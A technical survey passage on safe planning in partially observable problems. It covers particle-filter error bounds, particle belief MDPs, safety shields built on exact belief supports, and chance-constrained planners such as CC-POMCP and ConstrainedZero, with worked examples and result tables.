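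When the error stays stable, it is usually because the belief hardly depends on where it started after enough moves and observations, so old errors fade. Under an assumption about the model, *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) proves that the error is at most $c/\sqrt{K}$ at every time step, with the same $c$ throughout. The result is for a variant called the conditional particle filter, in which one particle follows a prescribed path. Old errors do not fade for a rock whose quality never changes and which the robot has stopped observing, because nothing corrects an error in the share of particles that represent the rock as dangerous.

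Even a time-independent bound applies to one step at a time, whereas a robot needs a good belief throughout its run. In *Safety of particle filters*, Gerber (2025) studies a one-dimensional state that evolves linearly with Gaussian noise, where every observation is zero. He measures the filter's error by the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the particles and the true belief. For any number of particles, this error exceeds any chosen level below 0.5 infinitely often, with probability one.

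At every step there is a small but fixed chance that all the particles jump out of a given interval. The random numbers at different steps are independent, so over unlimited time this happens again and again. For 10,000 particles, the per-step chance that the proof guarantees is at most $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the result limits what anyone can prove but does not predict what will happen in a real run.

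Gerber's result for finite runs is more encouraging. To keep the error below $\kappa$ at all of the first $T$ steps, except with probability $q$, it is enough to have

$$K \ge C\,\frac{\big(1+\ln(1+1/\kappa)\big)^2}{\kappa^2}\,\ln\frac{T}{q}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $q = 1\%$, extending the run from 100 to 10,000 steps requires only 50% more particles. He also proves that on this problem, a filter that replaces independent random numbers with more evenly spread ones has an error that tends to zero over the whole infinite run as $K$ grows.

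*A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations* (Del Moral and Gerber, 2026) extends such results to a much larger class of models. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that any single update introduces, the error at every step up to the horizon is at most a constant times $\Delta\ln(1+1/\Delta)$. For $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.046 times the constant. The system's dynamics need not be stable, because the observations can keep the belief concentrated. However, when the model itself generates the observations, they meet the required condition only over finite horizons.

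A small value of any of these distances does not guarantee that the particles include a rare state. With a Kolmogorov distance of 0.01, an interval can hold 2% of the belief's probability and contain no particles. An error bound of 0.01 also allows a state with probability 0.0001 to be estimated as zero. Total variation is stricter, but if the belief has a density over a continuous space, it is always at its maximum, because the belief assigns zero probability to any finite set of points.

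How much of this applies to POMCP depends on how it updates its particles. Rejection sampling draws $K$ independent particles from the Bayes update of the old set, so a similar step-by-step argument should work as long as some particle can reproduce the observation. If none can, rejection sampling produces no updated set to analyse. Tree reuse fits the theorem of Crisan and Doucet less well, because the theorem assumes that resampling always returns the same number of particles, while the number that tree reuse returns varies.

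### The particle belief MDP

The theorems about filters don't include a planner. Lim and colleagues connect the two through a particle belief MDP, a fully observable planning problem whose states are whole particle sets. They write $C$ for the number of particles. Each state is a set $\bar b = \{(s_i, w_i)\}$ of $C$ particles with weights, and an action $a$ has these effects:

1. The reward is the weighted average of the particles' rewards.
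2. The simulator picks one particle in proportion to its weight and uses it to generate an observation $o$.
3. Every particle moves to a simulated next state $s_i'$.
4. Each weight is multiplied by the observation density, $w_i' = w_i\, Z(o \mid a, s_i')$.

Any planner for fully observable problems can work on this model. The main theorem compares its optimal action values $Q^*_{M}$ with those of the original POMDP, $Q^*_{P}$. For any accuracy $\varepsilon$, there is a number of particles for which

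$$|Q^*_{P}(b,a) - Q^*_{M}(\bar b,a)| \le \varepsilon$$

holds for all actions, with probability $1 - O(C^D e^{-tC})$. Here $D$ is the planning depth, and $t$ depends on the accuracy, the rewards and the model's probabilities.

The proof uses a planner that tries every action and $C$ sampled observations at every node, down to depth $D$, which makes it far too slow to run. Its estimates are close to the optimal values of both problems, so those values must be close to each other. A concentration inequality shows that the probability of a large error at any one node falls exponentially as $C$ grows. But the estimate must be accurate at every node, and the number of nodes grows roughly as $C^D$, so the bound is very sensitive to the horizon.

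The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards, a problem that ends within $D$ steps, and a formula for the observation density. It also assumes a bound on the Rényi divergence, which here is the largest ratio of a state sequence's probability after the observations to its probability before them. If later observations could raise a hazard's probability from 0.0001 to almost 1, the ratio is close to 10,000. The theorem's bound does not depend directly on the number of states, but rare states that the sensors can confirm affect it through this ratio.

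Lim and colleagues give an explicit number of particles that is enough:

$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V d}{\lambda}\right)^2,\ \frac{64V^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D\ln\frac{24\,|A|^{\frac{D+1}{D}}V^2D}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible absolute value, $d$ is the bound on the ratio, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The accuracy is $\varepsilon = 2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. With $V = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$, four actions, a depth of ten, $\delta = 5\%$ and $d$ up to 25, the formula requires about 106 million particles in each set. With a discount of 0.95, that many particles guarantee the action values only to within 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. With $d = 10{,}000$, the formula requires 16 trillion particles in each set.

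The result doesn't carry over to POMCP because it concerns weighted particles, and POMCP's particles have no weights. A second theorem covers an agent that plans and acts repeatedly, and shows that its expected return can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. However, it assumes an exact Bayes update after each real observation, which rules out particle deprivation, the failure that matters most for a shield. In their experiments, Lim and colleagues had to replace the exact update with a separate particle filter, which they made larger than the planner's particle sets so that likely states would be present.

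They also tested how performance depends on the number of particles, $C$, by running their planner, Sparse-PFT, on five tasks with a fixed number of simulations. As $C$ increased, the average return improved gradually in Laser Tag and the two versions of a pursuit task, but levelled off with fewer than ten particles in Light Dark and Sub Hunt.

This supports the theorem, but it also suggests that average return is a risky basis for choosing a particle count. Ten independent particles miss a state with a probability of 1% about 90% of the time, so a planner can reach its best average return while its particles miss nearly every unlikely state. More computation doesn't always help. In Light Dark, POMCPOW's return fell as its planning time rose from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, and Lim and colleagues suggest that single-particle beliefs made it overconfident.

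### DESPOT and recent extensions

DESPOT, another planner with unweighted particles, uses a small number of fixed scenarios instead of independent simulations. Each scenario consists of a start state and the random numbers that determine what happens under any sequence of actions. According to Lim and colleagues, the 2017 bound by Ye and colleagues on DESPOT's performance depends on the number of possible observations, so it cannot be applied to continuous ones. A policy must specify what to do after each observation it may receive, so more possible observations mean more possible policies and a greater chance that a bad one looks good on the fixed scenarios.

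A hazard that occurs in none of the scenarios DESPOT samples has no effect on its estimate of any policy's value. In 2019, Luo and colleagues extended the analysis to scenarios drawn from an importance distribution. This helps with hazards the designer has thought of, because the designer can sample them more often than they really occur.

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (autumn 2026) extends the theory to an agent that must also learn its model. Its regret bound includes particle error, planning error, error in the learned model, and a bias from assuming the state is known beyond the planning depth. Using more particles does not remove that bias.

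*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* builds on the particle belief MDP but replaces the expected cost with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. This makes the planner more sensitive to rare harm. Omitting a state of probability $u$ can change the CVaR by up to $u/\alpha$ times the range of costs, compared with $u$ times the range for the expected cost. With $\alpha = 1\%$, omitting the dangerous rock after seven favourable readings changes the CVaR by at most 0.6% of the range, so a planner could still accept the risk.

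### Close in value, different in support

In the model from *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, action $c$ is necessary in state $s_0$ but leads to a sink in $s_3$. Suppose the agent is in $s_3$ with probability $\eta$ and otherwise in $s_0$, and cannot tell which. Some policy completes the task with certainty if $\eta = 0$, but none does if $\eta$ is one in a billion. The total variation distance between these two beliefs is one billionth, and the value of any policy differs between them by at most a billionth of the range of returns.

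Whether a belief is winning is not a continuous function of its probabilities. A theorem that bounds the distance between the approximate belief and the true one is therefore not enough to determine whether the true belief is winning, unless the bound is smaller than the probability of every state that affects the answer.

Raising the penalty for harm doesn't remove the difference. In Lim and colleagues' formula, the number of particles grows with the square of the largest possible value, so a penalty that makes this value a thousand times larger requires more than a million times as many particles for the same absolute accuracy. An infinite penalty would rule out harm, but it violates the assumption that rewards are bounded.

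If the share of particles in each state converges to that state's true probability, then in a finite model every possible state eventually has at least one particle. This is the strongest argument for the claim that a "sufficiently large particle set" is safe. But the number of particles needed depends on the random draws and on the smallest nonzero probability in the belief, so no number fixed in advance guarantees that every possible state has a particle.

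### The cost of certifying one in a million

A designer can apply theorems about values to safety by defining the reward so that a policy's value is minus its probability of failure. The reward is −1 when the robot first enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Lim and colleagues prove their results only with discounting, though they expect similar ones to hold without it when the horizon is finite.

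Suppose the planner wants to certify that a policy fails with probability below $\lambda$. It draws $K$ start states independently from the exact belief, simulates the policy once from each, and records the share $\hat p$ of simulations that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true probability $p$ can lie above this share:

$$\Pr(p \ge \hat p + \lambda) \le e^{-2K\lambda^2}$$

Certifying $p < \lambda$ with confidence $1-\delta$ in this way takes $K = \ln(1/\delta)/(2\lambda^2)$ simulations, even if none of them fails. The table compares this number with the earlier exact calculation for runs without a failure, both at 95% confidence.

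| Failure probability to certify | Simulations by Hoeffding's inequality | Simulations by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 2,995 |
| one in a million | 1.5 trillion | 3.0 million |

Running 1.5 trillion simulations at a million per second would take 17 days for a single decision. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, from 0 to 1, and not their variance, which is small when failures are rare. The value bound of Lim and colleagues has the same dependence on $1/\lambda^2$. A designer who needs a small failure probability should therefore count failures directly instead of relying on a general bound for values.

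The exact calculation can also fail to certify an acceptable policy. If the policy's true failure probability is one in two million, three million simulations will all succeed only 22% of the time, so most attempts to certify it would fail. A weaker statement requires fewer simulations. By the calculation in the previous section, if the planner executes the policy only when no simulation fails, about 368,000 simulations keep the average risk of this rule below one in a million. That doesn't establish the safety of any particular policy the rule approves.

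All these numbers assume that the start states are drawn from the exact belief. In the grid, if the particle set omits $g_{13}$, three million simulations of the move east would produce no collisions. We would then certify a risk below one in a million, when the true risk is 0.54%.

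## Keeping a hard guarantee by tracking every possible state

A planner can avoid the problem of missing particles by also keeping a complete list of the states the robot might be in, called the exact belief support. It uses the particles to estimate the value of each action and the list to determine which actions it may execute. If the list is correct, the robot avoids unsafe states even with one particle.

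### Updating the support

Let $\Theta$ be the support before the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$. The new support is

$$\Theta' = \{\, s' \in S : Z^a_{s'o} > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P^a_{ss'} > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in \Theta \,\}$$

The update needs only a list of the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. A program can store the support as a string of bits, one for each state.

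Suppose the sensor in the slippery grid always reports the correct row but can be off by one column. The robot starts in $g_{11}$, moves east, and then moves south.

| Action | Possible landing cells | Sensor reading | New support |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | $g_{12}, g_{13}$ | $g_{12}$ | $\{g_{12}, g_{13}\}$ |
| South | $g_{22}, g_{32}, g_{23}, g_{33}$ | $g_{22}$ | $\{g_{22}, g_{23}\}$ |

The reading after the first move makes $g_{13}$ less likely but doesn't rule it out, so it stays in the support. The reading after the second move rules out row 3. If the robot had tried to move east again instead, the shield would have blocked the move because of the obstacle in $g_{15}$, even if no particle had been in $g_{13}$.

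### Why the number of particles no longer matters

We can prove by induction that the true state is always in the tracked support. The start state is in the initial support. If the current state is in the support, the next state must be too, because the robot can only make transitions and receive observations that have a probability above zero, and the update keeps every state that such a transition can reach and that could produce the observation received.

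The tracked support also stays in the winning region, because it starts there and the shield allows an action only if the new support is in the region for every possible observation. Supports in the winning region contain no unsafe states, so the true state is never unsafe. The region is built so that the shield always allows at least one action from each of its supports.

This argument does not depend on the number of particles $K$. If the particles misrepresent the belief, the planner may choose a poor action, but only an allowed one. If no particles remain, the planner can still take any allowed action, or draw new particles from the support. The new particles would not match the belief's probabilities, but each would be a possible state.

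The guarantee requires checking only the actions the robot executes. Checking simulated actions as well improves the value estimates but can use a lot of memory. The largest Rocksample task has 1.2 million states, so storing one support takes 150 kilobytes at one bit per state. A search with 40,000 simulations can add as many as 40,000 nodes, and storing a support in each would take about 6 gigabytes.

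Reaching the goal also requires a fair policy, and plain POMCP need not be fair. Junges and colleagues point out that choosing randomly among all allowed actions is enough. A planner could therefore take a random allowed action with a small fixed probability at each step and otherwise follow POMCP. By their theorem, it would then reach the goal with probability one, though with a somewhat lower average return.

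### Guaranteed payoffs in POMCP

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) applied this separation to POMCP several years before the particle-based shields. The designer sets a threshold $t$, and the planner must find the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose discounted payoff is at least $t$ in every possible run.

Their example is a robot that has to mine ore of an unknown type. The ore is type 1 with probability 90% and type 2 otherwise. Each type has its own mining mode, which always works on that type and fails catastrophically on the other. A safe mode succeeds 60% of the time and does nothing otherwise. The robot can also use one step to run a sensor that identifies the ore with certainty. Success earns a reward of 100, halved for each step of delay.

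| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use the type 1 mode at once | 45 | 0 |
| Repeat the safe mode until it succeeds | 37.5 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Try the safe mode once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

Ordinary POMCP looks for the policy in the first row, which ends in catastrophe 10% of the time. The second row shows that this requirement is stricter than an almost-sure specification. A robot that keeps trying the safe mode succeeds with probability one, but its worst payoff is 0 because it could in principle fail forever.

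Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the best payoff a policy can guarantee after a given history depends only on the belief support. Even if type 2 ore had a probability of one in a billion, the first policy's worst payoff would still be 0. The guaranteed payoff $v(\Theta)$ solves the equation

$$v(\Theta) = \max_{a}\ \min_{o}\ \big[\, r(\Theta,a) + \gamma\, v(\Theta'_{a,o}) \,\big]$$

Here $r(\Theta,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\Theta'_{a,o}$ is the support after action $a$ and observation $o$. The minimum is over all possible observations, as if an opponent chose them. The equation assumes that states with the same observation give the same reward for each action.

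The planner also tracks how much payoff the robot still needs, and allows an action only if the expression in brackets reaches this amount for every possible observation. Suppose the threshold is 12. The sensor alone guarantees a payoff of 25, so a failed attempt in the safe mode still leaves a guarantee of $0.5 \times 25 = 12.5$, and the planner allows the attempt. If it fails, the robot needs $12/0.5 = 24$ from the next step on. Another failure would leave a guarantee of only 12.5, so the planner now allows only the sensor, which guarantees 25.

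Their algorithm, G-POMCP, computes the guaranteed payoffs before the run. It stores the support and the required payoff in every node of the search tree and considers only allowed actions, both in simulations and in the real run. They prove that every run meets the threshold "independently of how precisely the algorithm approximates beliefs", as long as some policy can guarantee the threshold from the initial support. They keep the support update separate from the particles because of particle deprivation.

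The largest model in the timing tests was a version of Rocksample with 10,207 states. It needed 184 seconds of preparation and then 0.8 seconds per decision. A model of a robot in a hallway, with 2,039 states, needed two seconds of preparation and 1.3 seconds per decision. Computing the guaranteed payoffs can take exponential time, but the computed values approach them from below, so the designer can stop early and still rely on the result.

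Stricter thresholds reduced the average payoff. In Rocksample, the payoff stayed at about 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In the hallway task, it fell by 14%, from about 7,137 with a threshold of 0 to about 6,161 with a threshold of 5,150. The experiments varied the threshold but not the number of particles, so they don't show how much payoff a planner loses when it has too few particles.

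A payoff threshold also does not by itself keep a run out of unsafe states. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a late crash, so a run that has already earned more than the threshold could still crash. A designer who wants to rule out crashes at any time should use a winning region instead.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues use exact supports to protect agents that learn by trial and error. Their state estimator tracks the support, and the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The agent is a neural network, so it has no particles, and it may start with no useful knowledge of the task.

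They trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each and counted the episodes in which an agent violated the safety specification. The table gives averages over the six tasks for the learning algorithm REINFORCE.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

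No violations occurred in 30,000 training episodes, 5,000 on each of six tasks. The average failure rate is therefore below about 0.01% at 95% confidence, whereas ten clean runs would only show that it is below about 26%. The experiment tests whether the software implements the theorem correctly, but not what happens when the model is wrong, because the shield and the simulated environment use the same graph.

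The bottom two rows show that an agent trained behind a shield is not reliably safe without it. Telling the agent which states are possible doesn't make it reliably safe either. In one example, an unshielded agent with access to its belief support valued a move south at 784 and a move west at 733. Moving south risked a trap with a penalty of 1,000, but the agent moved south twice and hit the trap.

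Agents that act at random provide the clearest evidence that safety doesn't depend on a good belief estimate. In the Obstacle grid, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

Reaching the goal can take much longer in other tasks. In Evade, where the agent must get to an exit before a faster robot catches it, a random agent with a shield reached the exit in only 8% of episodes, compared with 1% without one. In Refuel, the shield lowered performance when episodes were very short. An unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent had to turn back and recharge.

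### Computing the winning region

The solver has to find supports from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. In the grid example, the supports $\{g_{12}, g_{13}\}$, $\{g_{22}, g_{23}\}$ and $\{g_{32}, g_{33}\}$ and their subsets meet this requirement if the outer wall stops the robot from overshooting row 1. The robot can move south from row 1, which takes it to row 2 or 3, and then north again, so it always stays in these six cells, none of which is an obstacle. The sensor reports the row correctly, so each new support is again one of the three or a subset of one.

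These supports are enough for a shield that only has to avoid obstacles. An almost-sure reach-avoid specification also requires each support to have a path to the goal within the region, and moving up and down in one room doesn't provide such a path.

The difficulty is the number of supports. Junges and colleagues report 1.1 billion supports for the Obstacle grid with 37 states and about $10^{26}$ for a Rocks task with 816 states. Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the model.

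One of the two approaches that Junges and colleagues compare treats every support as a state of a new, fully observable model, which it stores in compressed form as a decision diagram. It finds the largest possible winning region, but finished only three of their 12 test cases within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

The other approach uses a solver for logical constraints. Its variables describe which actions a policy takes after each observation and which states it can then reach. The constraints require that:

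- no unsafe state is reachable;
- every successor of a reachable state also counts as reachable;
- every reachable state outside the goal has a successor with a lower rank, so some path leads to the goal.

*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) introduced such an encoding for policies with little memory. The user must choose the amount of memory and the maximum path length in advance. When Junges and colleagues set these to two memory states and 30 steps, the method found policies in only four of the 12 cases.

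Their own method starts with policies that have no memory and reuses the ones it finds. In one of their examples, cells 6, 7 and 8 of a maze look identical to the agent. It must go south from cell 7 to reach the goal, but north from cells 6 and 8 to avoid danger to the south. No memoryless policy wins from $\{6, 8\}$, because one that goes north there would also go north in cell 7. The solver first finds a policy that wins from cells 1 and 5, which are north of 6 and 8. It can then add $\{6, 8\}$ to the starting points it can win from, since the agent can go north and follow that policy.

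This method took between two seconds and 13 minutes on each of the 12 cases. The slowest was the Rocks task with 816 states, which took 13,650 calls to the solver. The method can miss some winning supports, although it found the largest possible region wherever Junges and colleagues could check. A smaller region makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe. The region is usable after every round of the search, so a designer who runs out of time still has a valid shield if the region already includes the initial support.

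### Splitting the model into parts

Smaller models have far fewer supports, so several authors divide the model and compute a winning region for each part. Sheng and colleagues divide the grid into its four rooms. The first room's model includes the room's nine cells and the four cells outside it that are one move away, where the model ends.

The algorithm works backwards from the room with the goal. Once it has computed that room's winning region, it uses the winning cells just inside the room as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and it repeats this until no region changes. This let the factored shields finish on the largest tasks.

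The combined region can be smaller than the region of the whole model. In a second grid, Sheng and colleagues consider a robot in $g_{14}$, where moving east or south risks hitting an obstacle. The robot can keep going back west into the first room and moving east again until it overshoots into $g_{15}$, from where it can continue safely. In the whole model, this works with probability one. But the model of the first room ends when the robot lands in $g_{14}$, so it doesn't include another attempt, and the factored shield treats $g_{14}$ as losing. The combined region also leaves out winning supports that aren't contained in any single part of the model.

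*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* instead gives each part its own shield, which tracks the possible states within that part. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. The paper compares the time this takes with the time a single shield takes.

| Task | States in the whole model | Single shield | Compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|
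| Obstacle, 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20×20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10×10, battery 12 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16×16, battery 18 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Evade, 8×8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 10×10 | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 s |
| Intercept, 10×10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The abstract claims that the method can handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can. In this comparison, wherever the paper gives the size of the whole model, the largest model with a compositional shield is at most about five times as large as the largest with a single shield.

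The paper proves that if the parts cover all states and all possible starting points, no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an allowed action always exists. If the robot could be in either of two rooms, one room's shield might allow only a move east and the other's only a move west. The combined shield would then block every action, so the robot would need a safe way to stop. Carr and colleagues mention the same risk of deadlock for shields that only avoid unsafe states, so they use reach-avoid shields.

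### When the list of transitions is wrong

The guarantee depends on a complete list of possible transitions and observations, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. A designer could call the simulator many times and list every transition that occurs, but the list could miss rare transitions, just as a particle set can miss rare states, and any omission would affect every later run.

Whether an error in the list is dangerous depends on whether it adds transitions or omits them. If the list includes transitions that never happen, the tracked support may be larger than the true one, but it still contains the true state. Both steps of the proof still hold, so the robot avoids unsafe states. The extra states can only make the shield block more actions than necessary.

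If the list omits a real transition, the true state can leave the tracked support. Suppose the designer forgets that the robot can overshoot. After two moves east, the tracked support is $\{g_{13}\}$, so the shield allows both moves. But the real robot hits the obstacle in $g_{15}$ 4% of the time. More particles don't help if they come from the same faulty model.

Carr and colleagues prove that a reach-avoid shield remains valid if such a partial model has exactly the same transitions as the real one, with any probabilities above zero. They also prove that a shield that only avoids unsafe states remains valid if the partial model includes every real transition and possibly others. The sentence introducing the second theorem reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.

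Extra transitions can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal because a policy may rely on one of them. In the second grid, the robot reaches $g_{15}$ from $g_{14}$ by trying until it overshoots. If the real robot never overshoots, it will move back and forth forever without hitting anything or reaching the goal.

The theorems assume that the observations are modelled correctly, but the same reasoning applies to sensor errors. If the list omits that the sensor might report $g_{12}$ when the robot is in $g_{13}$, a single such reading removes the true state from the support. A designer who is unsure should therefore list every reading a state might plausibly produce and every movement the motors and the floor might allow.

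If no state in the tracked support could have led to the real observation, the updated support is empty. A particle set can become empty by chance, but an empty support proves that the model or the initial support is wrong, so the robot should switch to its emergency procedure. This check can detect an error too late, and it misses errors that happen to fit the observations.

### When nothing can be ruled out

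Exact tracking works well when observations eliminate states. If every state can produce every reading, observations eliminate none, and the support tends to grow as the robot moves. In a long corridor where each move takes the robot one or two cells forward, the robot could be in any of 11 cells after ten moves. A shield for such a robot may soon have to forbid every useful action. The initial support may not even be winning, which means no policy can meet the specification and the designer has to change the robot, the sensors or the requirement.

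For the same reason, the shield never lets the robot collect the rock that it examines with an 80% accurate sensor. In the Rocks tasks of Junges and colleagues, the robot can make progress because examining a rock from a neighbouring cell reveals its quality with certainty. The agent in Evade can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and in one example from Carr and colleagues it does so when the shield blocks two of its moves. A designer who wants a hard guarantee should look for a measurement that removes the uncertainty in this way, even if it is slow or expensive.

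Decisive observations matter even more for open-ended tasks, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) show in *Revelations* that an analysis based on supports can be wrong for such goals. In their example, an agent in state $q_0$ stays there with probability one half at each step and otherwise moves to $q_1$ for good, and no observation reveals which state it is in. After the first step, the support is always $\{q_0, q_1\}$. An analysis that counts this as a visit to $q_0$ concludes that the agent keeps returning there, but with probability one the agent eventually leaves for good.

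Belly and colleagues prove that the analysis is correct for this kind of goal if the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again. For almost-sure reach-avoid specifications, belief supports are sufficient even without this condition.

### Continuous states

For a continuous state such as position, the planner cannot list every possible state. It can instead track a simple shape, such as an interval or a box, that contains all of them. Suppose a robot is between 2.0 and 2.4 metres along a track. It moves forward 1 metre with an error of at most 0.1 metres, so it is now between 2.9 and 3.5 metres. A sensor with an error of at most 0.2 metres then reads 3.3 metres, so the robot must be between 3.1 and 3.5 metres.

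Another move of 1 metre could take the robot anywhere between 4.0 and 4.6 metres. If there is a ledge at 4.5 metres, the shield blocks the move, even if all the particles are near 3.3 metres and would stop short of the ledge. The proof is the same as for a list of states, as long as the shape always contains every possible position and the program rounds its limits outwards. In several dimensions the exact set can have a complicated outline. A box around it includes impossible positions, which makes the shield more cautious. The designer also has to compute a winning region for such shapes, for example by dividing the space into cells and treating a cell as possible whenever the shape touches it.

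The method works only if the errors have firm limits. The usual bell-curve model of sensor noise has none, so under that model no reading rules out a position. A designer can ignore errors beyond some size, but the guarantee then holds only while the errors stay within that limit. If each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of an error beyond the limit, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 readings is up to 0.1%, so the hard guarantee becomes a chance constraint.

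## Accepting a stated probability of harm when full tracking is impossible

A designer who cannot list every possible state can still limit the probability of harm. That probability has two parts: the risk from the states the planner has particles for, and the risk from the states it lacks. Suppose the particles omit states with a total belief probability of $u$ but represent the rest of the belief correctly. If a policy fails with probability $p_{\text{in}}$ from the represented states and $p_{\text{out}}$ from the omitted ones, its true failure probability is

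$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{in}} + u\,p_{\text{out}} \le p_{\text{in}} + u$$

In the grid, if all the particles are in $g_{12}$, the planner calculates a collision risk of zero for the second move east, but the true risk is 0.54%. The omitted probability is 2.7%. Most planners in this section limit only $p_{\text{in}}$, so a designer who relies on one of them needs a separate argument about $u$.

### Limiting the expected cost

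Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, extended POMCP to problems with a limit on cost. The designer gives each action in each state a cost $C(s,a)$, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest return that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \hat c$$

Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, still needs only a black-box simulator. Each simulation adds up both rewards and costs, and the search scores an action by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. According to *C-MCTS* (2023), the planner adjusts $\lambda$ after every simulation, using the average cost at the root of the tree. It raises $\lambda$ while this estimate is above the limit $\hat c$ and lowers it while the estimate is below.

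If failure costs 1 the first time it happens and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Discounting can make the expected cost much lower than that probability. At a discount of 0.95 per step, a certain crash after 90 steps has an expected cost of 0.0099, so it satisfies a limit of 0.01. A designer who wants a chance constraint should therefore leave the cost undiscounted and plan over a finite horizon.

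An expected-cost limit also permits strange policies. Suppose a warning light comes on in 1% of runs. A policy that always crashes after the warning and never crashes otherwise has an expected cost of 0.01. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) rules out such behaviour by limiting the expected cost after each history, not only from the start. It also notes that the best policy under an expected-cost limit may have to choose at random. If a fast route fails 2% of the time and a slow one never fails, a 1% limit allows the robot to choose between them by tossing a coin.

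CC-POMCP works only with discrete states and actions. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extends the approach to continuous ones. A later search algorithm, *Threshold UCT* (2024), handles cost limits with Pareto curves, which record the best trade-offs between reward and cost. It applies to problems where the agent sees the true state, so belief error doesn't arise.

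In CC-POMCP, belief error leads directly to more risk. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the move east has a 0.54% risk of collision. With accurate particles, the weight on cost rises until the planner avoids the move. But if no particle is in $g_{13}$, no simulation of that move ends in a collision. If the estimated cost stays below the limit, the weight falls to zero and collisions no longer affect which action the planner chooses. More simulations from the same particles only reduce the variance of this estimate.

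### Limiting the probability of failure

The ConstrainedZero planner of Moss and colleagues works directly with a chance constraint. It searches over beliefs instead of states and stores an estimated failure probability $F(b,a)$ next to the value of each action. When the search takes action $a$ at belief $b$, it first adds up the belief probability of the states in which that action fails at once. It then combines this immediate risk $p$ with an estimate $p'$ of the risk later in the run:

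$$p \leftarrow p + \delta\,(1-p)\,p'$$

The factor $\delta$ discounts later failures, so any value below 1 understates their probability. The estimate $p'$ comes from a neural network that Moss and colleagues train in advance on simulated runs.

Even with $\delta = 1$, the formula treats immediate and later failure as independent, which usually overstates the risk. For example, suppose a hidden fault is present in 1% of runs and would cause a failure at each of ten steps. Treating the steps as independent gives a total risk of 9.6%, but the true risk is 1%. The formula can also understate the combined risk, but by at most $p\,p'$, which is 0.01 percentage points if both risks are 1%.

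The neural network is a larger concern because its only inputs are the mean and standard deviation of the belief. In Light Dark, one of the test problems, the agent must stop within a distance of 1 from the origin. If half the belief is at −0.9 and half at 0.9, stopping always succeeds. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 27% of the belief outside the target. The planner calculates immediate risk from the belief itself, so that risk differs between the two cases, but the network estimates the same future risk for both.

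ConstrainedZero also doesn't apply the designer's threshold $\Delta_0$ strictly. Each belief in the tree has its own threshold $\Delta(b)$, which starts at $\Delta_0$ and changes after every risk estimate. An estimate above $\Delta(b)$ raises it by $\eta\,(1-\Delta_0)$, and any other estimate lowers it by $\eta\,\Delta_0$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\Delta_0$ is 1%, one estimate above the threshold raises it as much as 99 other estimates lower it. The planner keeps $\Delta(b)$ between the lowest and highest risk estimates of the available actions, so at least one action always qualifies. For the final choice it uses the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta_0$, so the limit can be looser than the designer's threshold but never stricter.

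The table shows failure rates over 100 runs per task. The last column is the highest failure rate compatible with ConstrainedZero's result at 95% confidence, calculated with the same one-sided method as for runs without a failure.

| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | No neural network | Upper limit for ConstrainedZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% | 4.7% |
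| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% | 3.0% |
| Underground carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% | 10% |

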